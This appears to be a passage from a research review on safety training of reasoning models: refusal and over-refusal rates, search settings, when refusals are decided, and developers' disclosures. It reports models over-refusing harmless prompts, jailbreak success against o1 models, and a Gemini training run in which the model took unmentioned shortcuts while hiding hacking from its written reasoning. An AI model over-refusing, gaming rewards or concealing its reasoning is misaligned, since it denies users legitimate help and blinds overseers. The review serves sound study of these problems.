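Safety training need not reduce reasoning accuracy. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same safety prompts in two ways, by imitation and by reinforcement learning with a general reward model. The model's refusal rate on risky requests rose from 26% to 59% with imitation and to 66% with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 49.2% to 47.5% with imitation but was 49.7% with reinforcement learning.

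Jia and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty, as entropy, at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning often changes direction. Reinforcement learning reduced average entropy from 0.24 to 0.09 on unsafe prompts, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 on mathematics, compared with 2.73 after imitation. Safety training can therefore narrow a model's exploration on unsafe prompts while largely preserving it on mathematics. They did not test whether the model refused harmless requests, so the higher refusal rate may have come with more over-refusal.

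### Data and reward as rival explanations

These results support a simpler explanation for shrinking answers than search settings. A model may stop reasoning because its prompts and rewards do not encourage it to continue. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* makes the related argument that training data quoting explicit safety rules creates a rigid link between remembering a rule and refusing.

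Chen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B several ways, keeping 8 rollouts and a limit of 8,192 tokens each time. All four versions below also learned from safe example answers and dropped the least informative rollouts.

| Additions | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Reward for usefulness on harmless prompts | 6.6% |
| KL penalty on harmless prompts | 7.8% |
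| Both | 1.2% |

Over-refusal also depends on the starting model. Plain GRPO with the same prompts and settings led to over-refusal rates of 0.8% and 2.0% in two Qwen3 models, and 6.4% and 25.6% in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Even without further training, adding a safety instruction at inference time raised GPT-5.2's over-refusal from 2.3% to 13.3% in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026).

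Data and reward clearly have large effects, but search settings may too. TARS varied the warm-up, the prompt mix and the reward but kept the number of rollouts and the length limit fixed, so it can't show whether search settings matter more or less than data and reward. Tan and colleagues varied group size in mathematics, but none of these safety studies includes a similar comparison.

Chen and colleagues varied how many of the eight rollouts they used in each update. Keeping six gave the best results across three model sizes, and keeping only two generally made results worse. The discarded rollouts still counted towards the group average, so discarding rollouts is not the same as sampling fewer. Their safety measure also averages harmful answers with over-refusal, which hides any trade-off between the two.

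*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes safety training in which each prompt asks the model to think for a random number of tokens between 0 and 4,000. The reward combines a safety score with a penalty for missing that target. Because the target is part of the reward, this design does not measure the effect of a length limit under an unchanged reward.

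The two explanations can also work together. Training on harmless prompts reduces refusals only if some rollouts contain a useful answer. If a model refuses so often that it helps in only 1% of attempts, most groups of 8 will contain no useful answer, but a group of 64 is much more likely to include one. Adding harmless data late in training might then work much better with large groups, while a model trained on it from the start may never need large groups.

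A direct test would be feasible at TARS's scale, where each run took 5 to 10 hours on four graphics processors. Researchers could do eight runs, training on harmful prompts alone and on an equal mix, with groups of 8 and 64 and limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. The larger groups would take more compute, and a fair comparison would need to control for the total number of rollouts. Researchers would also need to record refusal style, because TARS's benchmarks measure only whether an attack succeeds and whether the model refuses.

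## Measurements of trained models: does longer reasoning change the refusal?

TARS and similar systems train a model to reason before deciding whether to refuse, on the assumption that reasoning improves the decision. TARS reasons longer about unclear requests, but this doesn't show that its decisions improve, because a model can reason at length and still give the answer it would have given immediately. A more direct test is to vary how long a trained model reasons without changing its weights.

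### The case for longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran this test at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the reasoning effort they asked for and measured how often an attacker could make the model break a rule. In many of their tests the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased, although the models had no special training against the attacks. They compare the model to a judge, and argue that a judge with more time applies a clear law more reliably. They leave the problem of writing a clear law to other research.

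Two of their tests concern refusals directly. In the first, they combined 60 prompts that violate OpenAI's content policies with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the answers. The score rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more. In the second, 40 human testers tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level and tried each prompt at the other four levels.

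Testers needed about twice as many attempts per success at the highest level (22.6) as at the lowest (11.0), and around 16 at each of the three levels in between. The small differences among those three could easily be due to chance, which can move an average based on 20 successes by three or four attempts. Prompts found at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 30% at the next and about 20% at the top three.

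More reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could freely reword a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests. Much of the information had legitimate uses, and once the wording no longer showed a harmful purpose, answering might not break the policy.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at the chosen length and prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B went from obeying an explicit instruction to ignore commands inside a document in about 35% of cases to obeying it in 75%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3-8B refusing about 70% of them at every length. The prompt states the rule in the document task,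 whereas a model facing a harmful request has to know the rule and decide whether it applies.

Longer reasoning can also help a model notice harm. In one experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the model could recognize the harmful purpose only by combining facts scattered through a long document. With 64,000-token documents, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe responses 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. This measure is lenient because it counts every response as safe unless the judge gives it the worst of five scores.

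In other tests, reasoning made models more compliant. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), switching on reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in Qwen3-8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B version and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B version. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests that would shift power from one party to another, reports that reasoning cut the odds of refusal across eight models to 0.31 times their level without reasoning, and to 0.21 times at a higher effort level. A model that refused half of these requests without reasoning would therefore refuse 24% with it, and 17% at the higher effort level. The uncertainty is large (0.11 to 0.88 for the 0.31 figure), and fewer refusals need not mean less safety if some of the requests are legitimate.

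Longer reasoning therefore seems to help when the model has something to work out, such as how a stated rule applies or what a long document implies. There is less to work out when a harmful request is plainly worded.

### What the first reasoning token predicts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) asked in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* whether it is possible to tell if a model will refuse or comply before it writes any reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and used four safety classifiers to label each final answer as a refusal or compliance.

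For each prompt, Ri and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed, at the first reasoning token. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the model would end up refusing or complying. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second probe, which saw only the text of the first token, did little better than guessing, so the information is in the model's internal state. They found that it appears mostly at the very end of the prompt.

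This result shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the model has already decided. If careful reasoning always led to refusal on one prompt and compliance on another, a probe could learn to tell the two prompts apart even though the reasoning determined both outcomes.

The probe results are also consistent with some prompts being undecided when reasoning begins. The probes' balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliances equal weight, was between 76% and 88%. If refusals and compliances are equally common, and a probe is always right about decided prompts but guesses at random on the rest, then 24% of prompts could be undecided at 88% accuracy, and 48% at 76% accuracy.

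### Cutting the reasoning and sampling again

Ri and colleagues also tested the reasoning itself, by resampling answers from partial reasoning:

1. They sampled eight separate lines of reasoning for each prompt.
2. They cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length.
3. From each cut they sampled eight final answers and calculated the share q that refused.
4. They averaged 4q(1 − q), which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly.

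If seven answers refuse and one complies, the measure is 0.44, and if every answer were a coin flip, it would average 0.875. The measured average was below 0.2 even at the 20% cut, and fell further at later cuts. The average would be 0.2 if each partial line of reasoning led to the same outcome about 94% of the time.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. Their method only partly supports this, because it measures how much the answers from a single cut disagree and doesn't compare answers across cuts. A line of reasoning could produce eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight harmful answers when cut at 60%, and the measure would be zero both times. The procedure also samples final answers straight from the cut, so it doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had resumed reasoning.

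Agreement after 20% also does not mean that the model decided before it began reasoning. If four of the eight lines of reasoning for a prompt always led to refusal and the other four always led to compliance, the measure would again be zero, even though the opening of the reasoning had determined whether the model refused.

In a separate test, Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, then took the majority label for each set. The label stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Reasoning made three of the models more compliant on both harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. No model became both safer on harmful prompts and more helpful on harmless ones. Forcing the models to reason past the point where they would naturally stop changed little.

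A change in up to 30% of prompts is still substantial, and majority labels miss smaller effects. For example, a prompt whose refusal rate fell from 95% to 55% would keep its label. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with measures that count any shift, and reached broadly the same conclusion.

They also looked for visible changes of mind, and found that 15% to 34% of the lines of reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. When they resampled 100 answers before and after each switch, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the switch, so real deliberation occurs but is rare.

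### Studies that place the decision later

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used a similar method but compared different lines of reasoning for the same prompt. They sampled five lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each line. In all four models tested, answers that shared a line of reasoning varied much less than the full set of answers to the same prompt. The reasoning therefore carries information about the answer that the prompt alone does not.

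To find where in the reasoning the outcome became fixed, they chose 32 prompts per model on which some lines of reasoning led to refusal and others to compliance. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and let the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer, which avoids one weakness of the method used by Ri and colleagues. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often fixed after one sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences that meant almost the same thing led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually over the whole reasoning.

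GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, while the distilled model had no documented safety training of its own. This could explain the difference, but a comparison of one model of each kind can't establish that. Because of how the prompts were selected, the experiment also shows only where the decision falls when reasoning matters, but not how often reasoning matters.

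In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise refusals and applied it at every position in the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed text closes the reasoning. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, which performed better on safety tests, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the poorly aligned models refuse more often.

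The probe may have partly measured whether the model recognised a harmful topic, not just whether it intended to refuse, because its training examples of refusals came from harmful prompts and its other examples from ordinary conversations. There is better evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end. Yin and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that lowered the probe's score there. Switching some of them off cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

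### Whether the accounts can be reconciled

Separating differences between prompts from differences between attempts at the same prompt resolves much of the disagreement. Many prompts nearly always get the same outcome, and a probe can identify them before reasoning starts. On borderline prompts, the outcome varies between attempts, and the opening of the reasoning often determines the outcome. Ri and colleagues averaged over both kinds of prompt, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the decision only on borderline ones.

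This also helps explain the results for GPT-OSS-20B. The average variation at the 20% cut can be low even when the model decides gradually on a few borderline prompts, as long as most prompts are clear.

The late drop is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because Yin and colleagues found it in the same distilled Llama model whose outcomes were often fixed after one sentence. The closing text is almost identical every time, so it can't by itself explain why some attempts end in refusal and others in compliance. The difference must come from earlier text, which the attention heads attend to at the end. On this interpretation, the first sentence determines whether the model will refuse, the model continues to recognise the harm, and the drop occurs when the model turns its reasoning into an answer. Nobody has tested this by measuring both effects on the same attempts.

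*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the view that refusal depends on both the model's internal activations and its written reasoning, and that each can influence the other. In the same distilled Llama model, changing the activations reversed refusals less often when the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed than when they removed it. Refusals were reversed most often when the model rewrote its reasoning under the changed activations.

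### Over-refusal after safety training

If models decide early, safety training might work mainly by making refusal the default rather than by improving judgement. Over-refusal is one sign of this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested two safety methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. SafePath trains the model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder, and STAR-1 trains it on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

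In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the same two methods on the same base model and found almost no over-refusal. *STAR-S* (2026) reports increases in over-refusal between these extremes for STAR-1 on two larger models.

| Study | Base model | Before | SafePath | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.6% | 41.2% | 36.4% |
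| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.4% | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| *STAR-S* | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10.4% | Not given | 14.4% |
| *STAR-S* | Qwen3-14B | 4.4% | Not given | 13.2% |

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the SafePath figures for the 7B model correspond to 103 refusals in one study and none in the other, a difference that chance can't explain. Lee and colleagues' test does detect refusals, so that can't explain the difference either. They measured 43.6% over-refusal with it when they trained the same model on DirectRefusal, the short-thought dataset described earlier.

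The safety training may have had a stronger effect in the study with high over-refusal, where both methods raised the share of safe responses to openly harmful requests from 72% to 100%. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, SafePath barely lowered the 7B model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, from 57.0% to 55.2%. STAR-1 worked much better on their Llama model, where harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 54.0% to 3.5%, and over-refusal also rose. The figures of 41.2% and 36.4% may therefore describe particular versions of the trained models better than the methods in general.

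Ri and colleagues used harder harmless prompts and tested nine safety methods, including STAIR, whose original evaluation did not measure over-refusal. The table shows three of these methods. They used the training-free version of SafePath, which inserts a five-word safety reminder at the start of the reasoning.

| Model | Over-refusal before | SafePath reminder | STAR-1 | STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
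| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% | 13.5% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 21.2% | 49.1% | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 38.5% | 71.9% | 45.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.9% | 48.8% | 14.8% | 68.6% |

STAIR cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 53.8%. In GPT-OSS-20B, that rate stayed at about 26%, while over-refusal rose by 24 percentage points. Tree search may not have caused this increase, because STAIR also includes a warm-up and preference training, and Ri and colleagues applied its recipe to models that already had their own style of reasoning. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B refuse fewer harmless prompts but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

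More varied training data may reduce over-refusal. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), expanding a safety dataset from 500 to 3,000 examples nearly eliminated it, with little effect on other abilities. The paper suggests that a small dataset teaches the model to check for harm but shows it too few kinds of harmless request.

### An inference about breadth and depth

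Adding the five-word SafePath reminder to the start of the reasoning also raised Phi-4-Reasoning's over-refusal by 33 percentage points, without any training. If the opening often determines whether a model refuses, a tree search should change refusals more by trying many different openings than by looking further ahead from a few. This is an inference from measurements of trained models, and no study described here has tested it by varying a search.

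The earlier example compared eight independent rollouts with a tree that has a single opening. The table adds the arrangements between those two, and cases where the opening matters less. Each figure is the chance that at least one of eight complete replies contains the desired refusal, which again appears in 10% of independent attempts. In the middle column, a fifth of openings lead to the desired refusal half the time, and the rest never lead to it.

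| Arrangement of the eight replies | Opening decides | Opening partly decides | Opening has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 openings, 1 ending each | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 4 openings, 2 endings each | 34% | 48% | 57% |
| 2 openings, 4 endings each | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 1 opening, 8 endings | 10% | 20% | 57% |

Under STAIR's reward, a bare refusal earns 1 and a detailed harmful answer earns −3, so the expected rewards of two openings that reliably lead to opposite outcomes differ by 4. Once every next step leads to a refusal at least 95% of the time, the expected rewards of two such steps can differ by only 0.2. STAIR trains only on pairs with a large enough difference, so it would exclude most comparisons deep in such a branch.

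This reasoning is better supported for whether a model refuses than for how it refuses. The studies above labelled answers as refusals or compliance, or scored how far they complied, but none recorded refusal style at each point in the reasoning. A model might commit to refusing in its first sentence and decide only at the end whether to offer safe help. That late choice can be worth 1.5 under STAIR's reward, so searching over final answers could still change refusal style substantially.

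Evidence from games offers only loose support. Hamrick and colleagues found that a two-step depth limit was enough in most of the tasks they tested, but a value estimate replaced the steps beyond that limit.

Training can also change when a model decides whether to refuse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a method that moves this decision ahead of the reasoning. Models trained with it reliably refused harmful requests and over-refused less than those trained with a competing method, though some over-refusal remained. Training that rewarded useful revisions during reasoning might move the decision later, which would make depth matter more.

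Lee and colleagues found that the reasoning in training examples can matter too. When they removed it from their refusal examples, the average of the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7B model but fell slightly for the smallest Qwen3 model. Because they removed all of the reasoning, including the opening, it is unclear whether the later steps contributed.

Two findings would count against the inference. The first is that continuations from the same opening often end differently, which would mean the decision is not made early. Researchers could test this before any training by cutting the reasoning at 20%, letting the model continue from that point several times, and comparing the final outcomes. The second is that greater depth changes refusal rates as much as more openings do, which would make the inference wrong. Researchers could test this by training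 one model with the same reward and the same number of search tokens while varying the number of openings and the depth limit separately.

Requests whose harm emerges only from a long document are the most likely exception. More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B much safer on such requests, so a search that stopped after the opening would probably miss the harm.

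## What developers publish about these settings and about refusal style

Applying any of these findings to a widely used model requires knowing how its developer trained it. Some developers of open models publish most of their search settings. The safety documents for the leading closed models describe training briefly and the finished model's behavior at much greater length.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its training settings in unusual detail. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to copy. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and the response had the right format. Using GRPO, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question at a temperature of 1, with a length limit of 32,768 tokens. It doubled the limit to 65,536 at step 8,200 of 10,400. Response length and performance both jumped at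 that step, which DeepSeek attributes to the new limit.

DeepSeek describes no change to the reward at that point, so a search setting seems to have changed how long the model reasons. But DeepSeek doesn't report a parallel run that kept the old limit, and responses had already been growing throughout training. Part of the jump may also be mechanical. Suppose 10% of responses were hitting the old limit and would have averaged 45,000 tokens if left to finish. Raising the limit would immediately add about 1,200 tokens to the average, before the model had learned anything. Accuracy could also rise because responses that used to be cut off would now reach an answer. The controlled comparisons described earlier are better evidence of how a limit affects what a model learns.

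DeepSeek then trained R1 itself, starting with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The first stage of reinforcement learning again used 16 rollouts and a limit of 32,768 tokens. It also set GRPO's clipping limit to 10, where 0.2 is typical, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping stopped rewarding the increase. In the earlier example, a token that starts at 1% needs at least 22 batches to reach 50% under the typical limit, but only two under DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reports that a lower value can harm performance by blocking learning from many tokens, and that a higher one may make training unstable. A rare way of opening a reply could therefore spread much faster in one developer's training than in another's, even if both report 16 rollouts.

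The second stage introduced general prompts, including safety prompts, only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference-based rewards risked reward hacking. DeepSeek also lowered the temperature to 0.7 because higher values made the text incoherent at this stage, but the lower temperature reduces exploration. If the choice between the two replies in the phone example depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.7 cuts the reasoned reply's share from 10% to about 4%. The chance that a group of 16 contains at least one reasoned reply then falls from 81% to 49%.

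The safety reward came from a model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Those labels don't favor a refusal with safe help over a bare apology. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and responses earned only that set's reward, so useful advice in a refusal earned nothing extra. The helpfulness reward depended only on the final answer, but the safety reward also depended on the written reasoning.

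### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. To avoid very long outputs from Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for general use, the developers set a maximum response length of about 8,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 16,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

They also controlled length by choosing among finished models. After DPO, they picked the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) at each of several length budgets, then compared the candidates' performance with their response length and tested them informally. They ran reinforcement learning on two of the DPO models and chose the final checkpoint based on average performance, a length analysis and another informal test.

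Choosing a checkpoint is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. It can shorten the released model's answers even if neither the reward nor the length limit favours brevity. A report that gave every training setting but not how developers chose the checkpoint would omit one cause of the model's response length.

### System cards for closed models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, has about one page on model data and training. It has about five pages on safe completions, OpenAI's approach to answering risky requests, and 28 on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. No heading in these or the other early chapters mentions rollouts, length limits or the length of reasoning before a refusal.

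Other recent documents divide their space similarly. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, the section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one section on data and training, followed by a long series of sections on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a summary of evaluations. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. Reviewing its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary from earlier cards.

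A document's outline can't show whether its text omits a number, and even a single page has room for a rollout count. But the descriptions can be very general. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* attributes part of that model's training to "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that can use more multi-step reasoning data, which is too vague to reveal a search budget.

The cards are more informative about where refusals come from, and they show why it would be difficult to trace a closed model's refusals to a search setting. Some refusals come from classifiers, separate programs that screen exchanges, rather than from the model itself. Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, and it acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will block some harmless uses. Anyone measuring over-refusal through the public product would count those blocks together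 with the model's own refusals.

The same model can also refuse differently for different users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Developers may also change refusals shortly before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of requests for help with evading biological screening. With OpenAI's external classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6, and an updated variant refused every request on the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI reported adjusting both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks worsened. A change within a week suggests a targeted fix, which could have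 overwritten whatever the model had learned about such requests from the earlier search.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, may affect refusals in Google's models more than reinforcement learning does. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* identifies SFT as a stage where intervening could strongly affect the model's safety and behaviour, and measures safety partly by over-refusal. If SFT has that much influence, the number of rollouts in later reinforcement learning might have little effect on Gemini's refusals. Search could still affect them earlier, if developers sampled several candidate answers and kept the best as examples.

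Developers also have reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues for protecting exact reasoning traces, because others can use a model's outputs to train another model to copy its abilities. This argument applies much less to the average length of the reasoning or the number of rollouts, although competitors could still learn something from a detailed training recipe.

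### How OpenAI changed refusal style

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) explains one change to refusals in more detail. It begins with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a show, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones has to guess the user's purpose, then either answer in full or refuse.

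Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on the user's apparent intent. According to the accompanying paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns from examples to reason about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity, and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user towards a safe alternative.

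The phone example shows how this can change refusal style. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1. It multiplies safety by helpfulness, which is one simple way to combine them. The refusal-based reward is what a grader would give after classifying the request as harmful.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Refusal-based reward | Safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
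| Refusal with safe help | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Vague instructions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |

In a group of seven bare refusals and one refusal with safe help, the refusal-based reward gives every reply an advantage of zero, while the graded reward gives the helpful refusal an advantage of 2.6. With these scores, a reply with vague instructions also scores higher than a bare refusal. It would score lower under STAIR's reward, which ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. How steeply the penalty rises with severity therefore matters as much as whether helpfulness is rewarded.

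OpenAI tested safe-completion training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which was trained this way, with the earlier model o3, which learned to refuse. The safe-completion models were safer on dual-use prompts (those with both harmless and harmful uses), and their remaining failures were less severe. They were also substantially more helpful because they replaced hard refusals with safe redirections and partial answers that a user could not act on to cause harm. Human and automated judges both preferred them.

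This is good evidence that a developer can choose a refusal style through the reward. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two products differ in many other ways. The method also includes new training examples, which may account for part of the shift.

Those examples may also allow the reward to work, since a developer who changed only the reward might see little effect until the rollouts included helpful refusals.

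Refusal style can also change without new training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it answers, aiming to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Whether a model refuses and how it refuses are therefore separate targets, and a disclosure should report both.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training error that had gone unnoticed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for reward hacking, such as passing a task's test without doing the task, had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

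*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from the Gemini 4 Argon report. Google analysed an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

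The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it overstates how many shortcuts the model stopped mentioning. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as signs of them did, the number openly discussed fell by only about 10%, while the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept discussing its shortcuts at about the same rate. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model discuss its shortcuts less, although the evidence comes from comparing two runs.

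The mistake concerned a reward, and Google did not vary a search budget. It is relevant to refusals because it shows that written reasoning can become a less accurate record of a model's behaviour when a grader reads it. DeepSeek applied its safety reward to the reasoning to catch harmful content there. A model trained this way could improve its score by not writing down its doubts about a harmful request. Its reasoning before refusals might then become shorter or blander without any change in how it decides. Anyone who compares reasoning lengths across models therefore needs to know which parts of a response the graders could read.

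### What a useful disclosure would contain

If developers published a few figures, outsiders could check most of the explanations so far. Developers would need to report these separately for safety prompts, because settings chosen for mathematics may be too tight or too loose for refusals.

| Disclosure | What it would help to explain |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt, temperature and clipping limit | Whether rare refusal styles could appear and spread |
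| Simulation count, selection rule, exploration constant and depth limit, for any tree search | What the search could reach and how it shaped the training target |
| Length limit, share of rollouts cut off, and their reward | Whether training favoured short reasoning |
| Parts of the response that each grader reads | Whether the model had a reason to hide or shorten its reasoning |
| Rules for choosing examples and checkpoints | Selection that happens outside the reward |
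| Reasoning length and refusal style after each training stage | When a change appeared |

Developers should report what share of rollouts was cut off at each of several points in training, because a low final share might mean only that the model has stopped reasoning at length.

Developers should also report the spread of reasoning lengths for refused requests. An average of 500 tokens could describe a model that always reasons for 500 tokens, or one that skips reasoning half the time and writes 1,000 tokens otherwise. A sample of 1,000 refusals would be enough to estimate the frequency of a refusal style that appears 10% of the time to within about two percentage points. Separate results with and without external classifiers would show which refusals the model had learned.

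Much of this would fit on one page, and developers could give ranges where exact settings are commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* already does this for data, ticking a box for "More than 1 million hours" of audio. A similar box for 9 to 16 rollouts per safety prompt would keep most of the training recipe private. Readers could still work out that a refusal style with a 1% chance of appearing in each rollout would be missing from at least 85% of groups.
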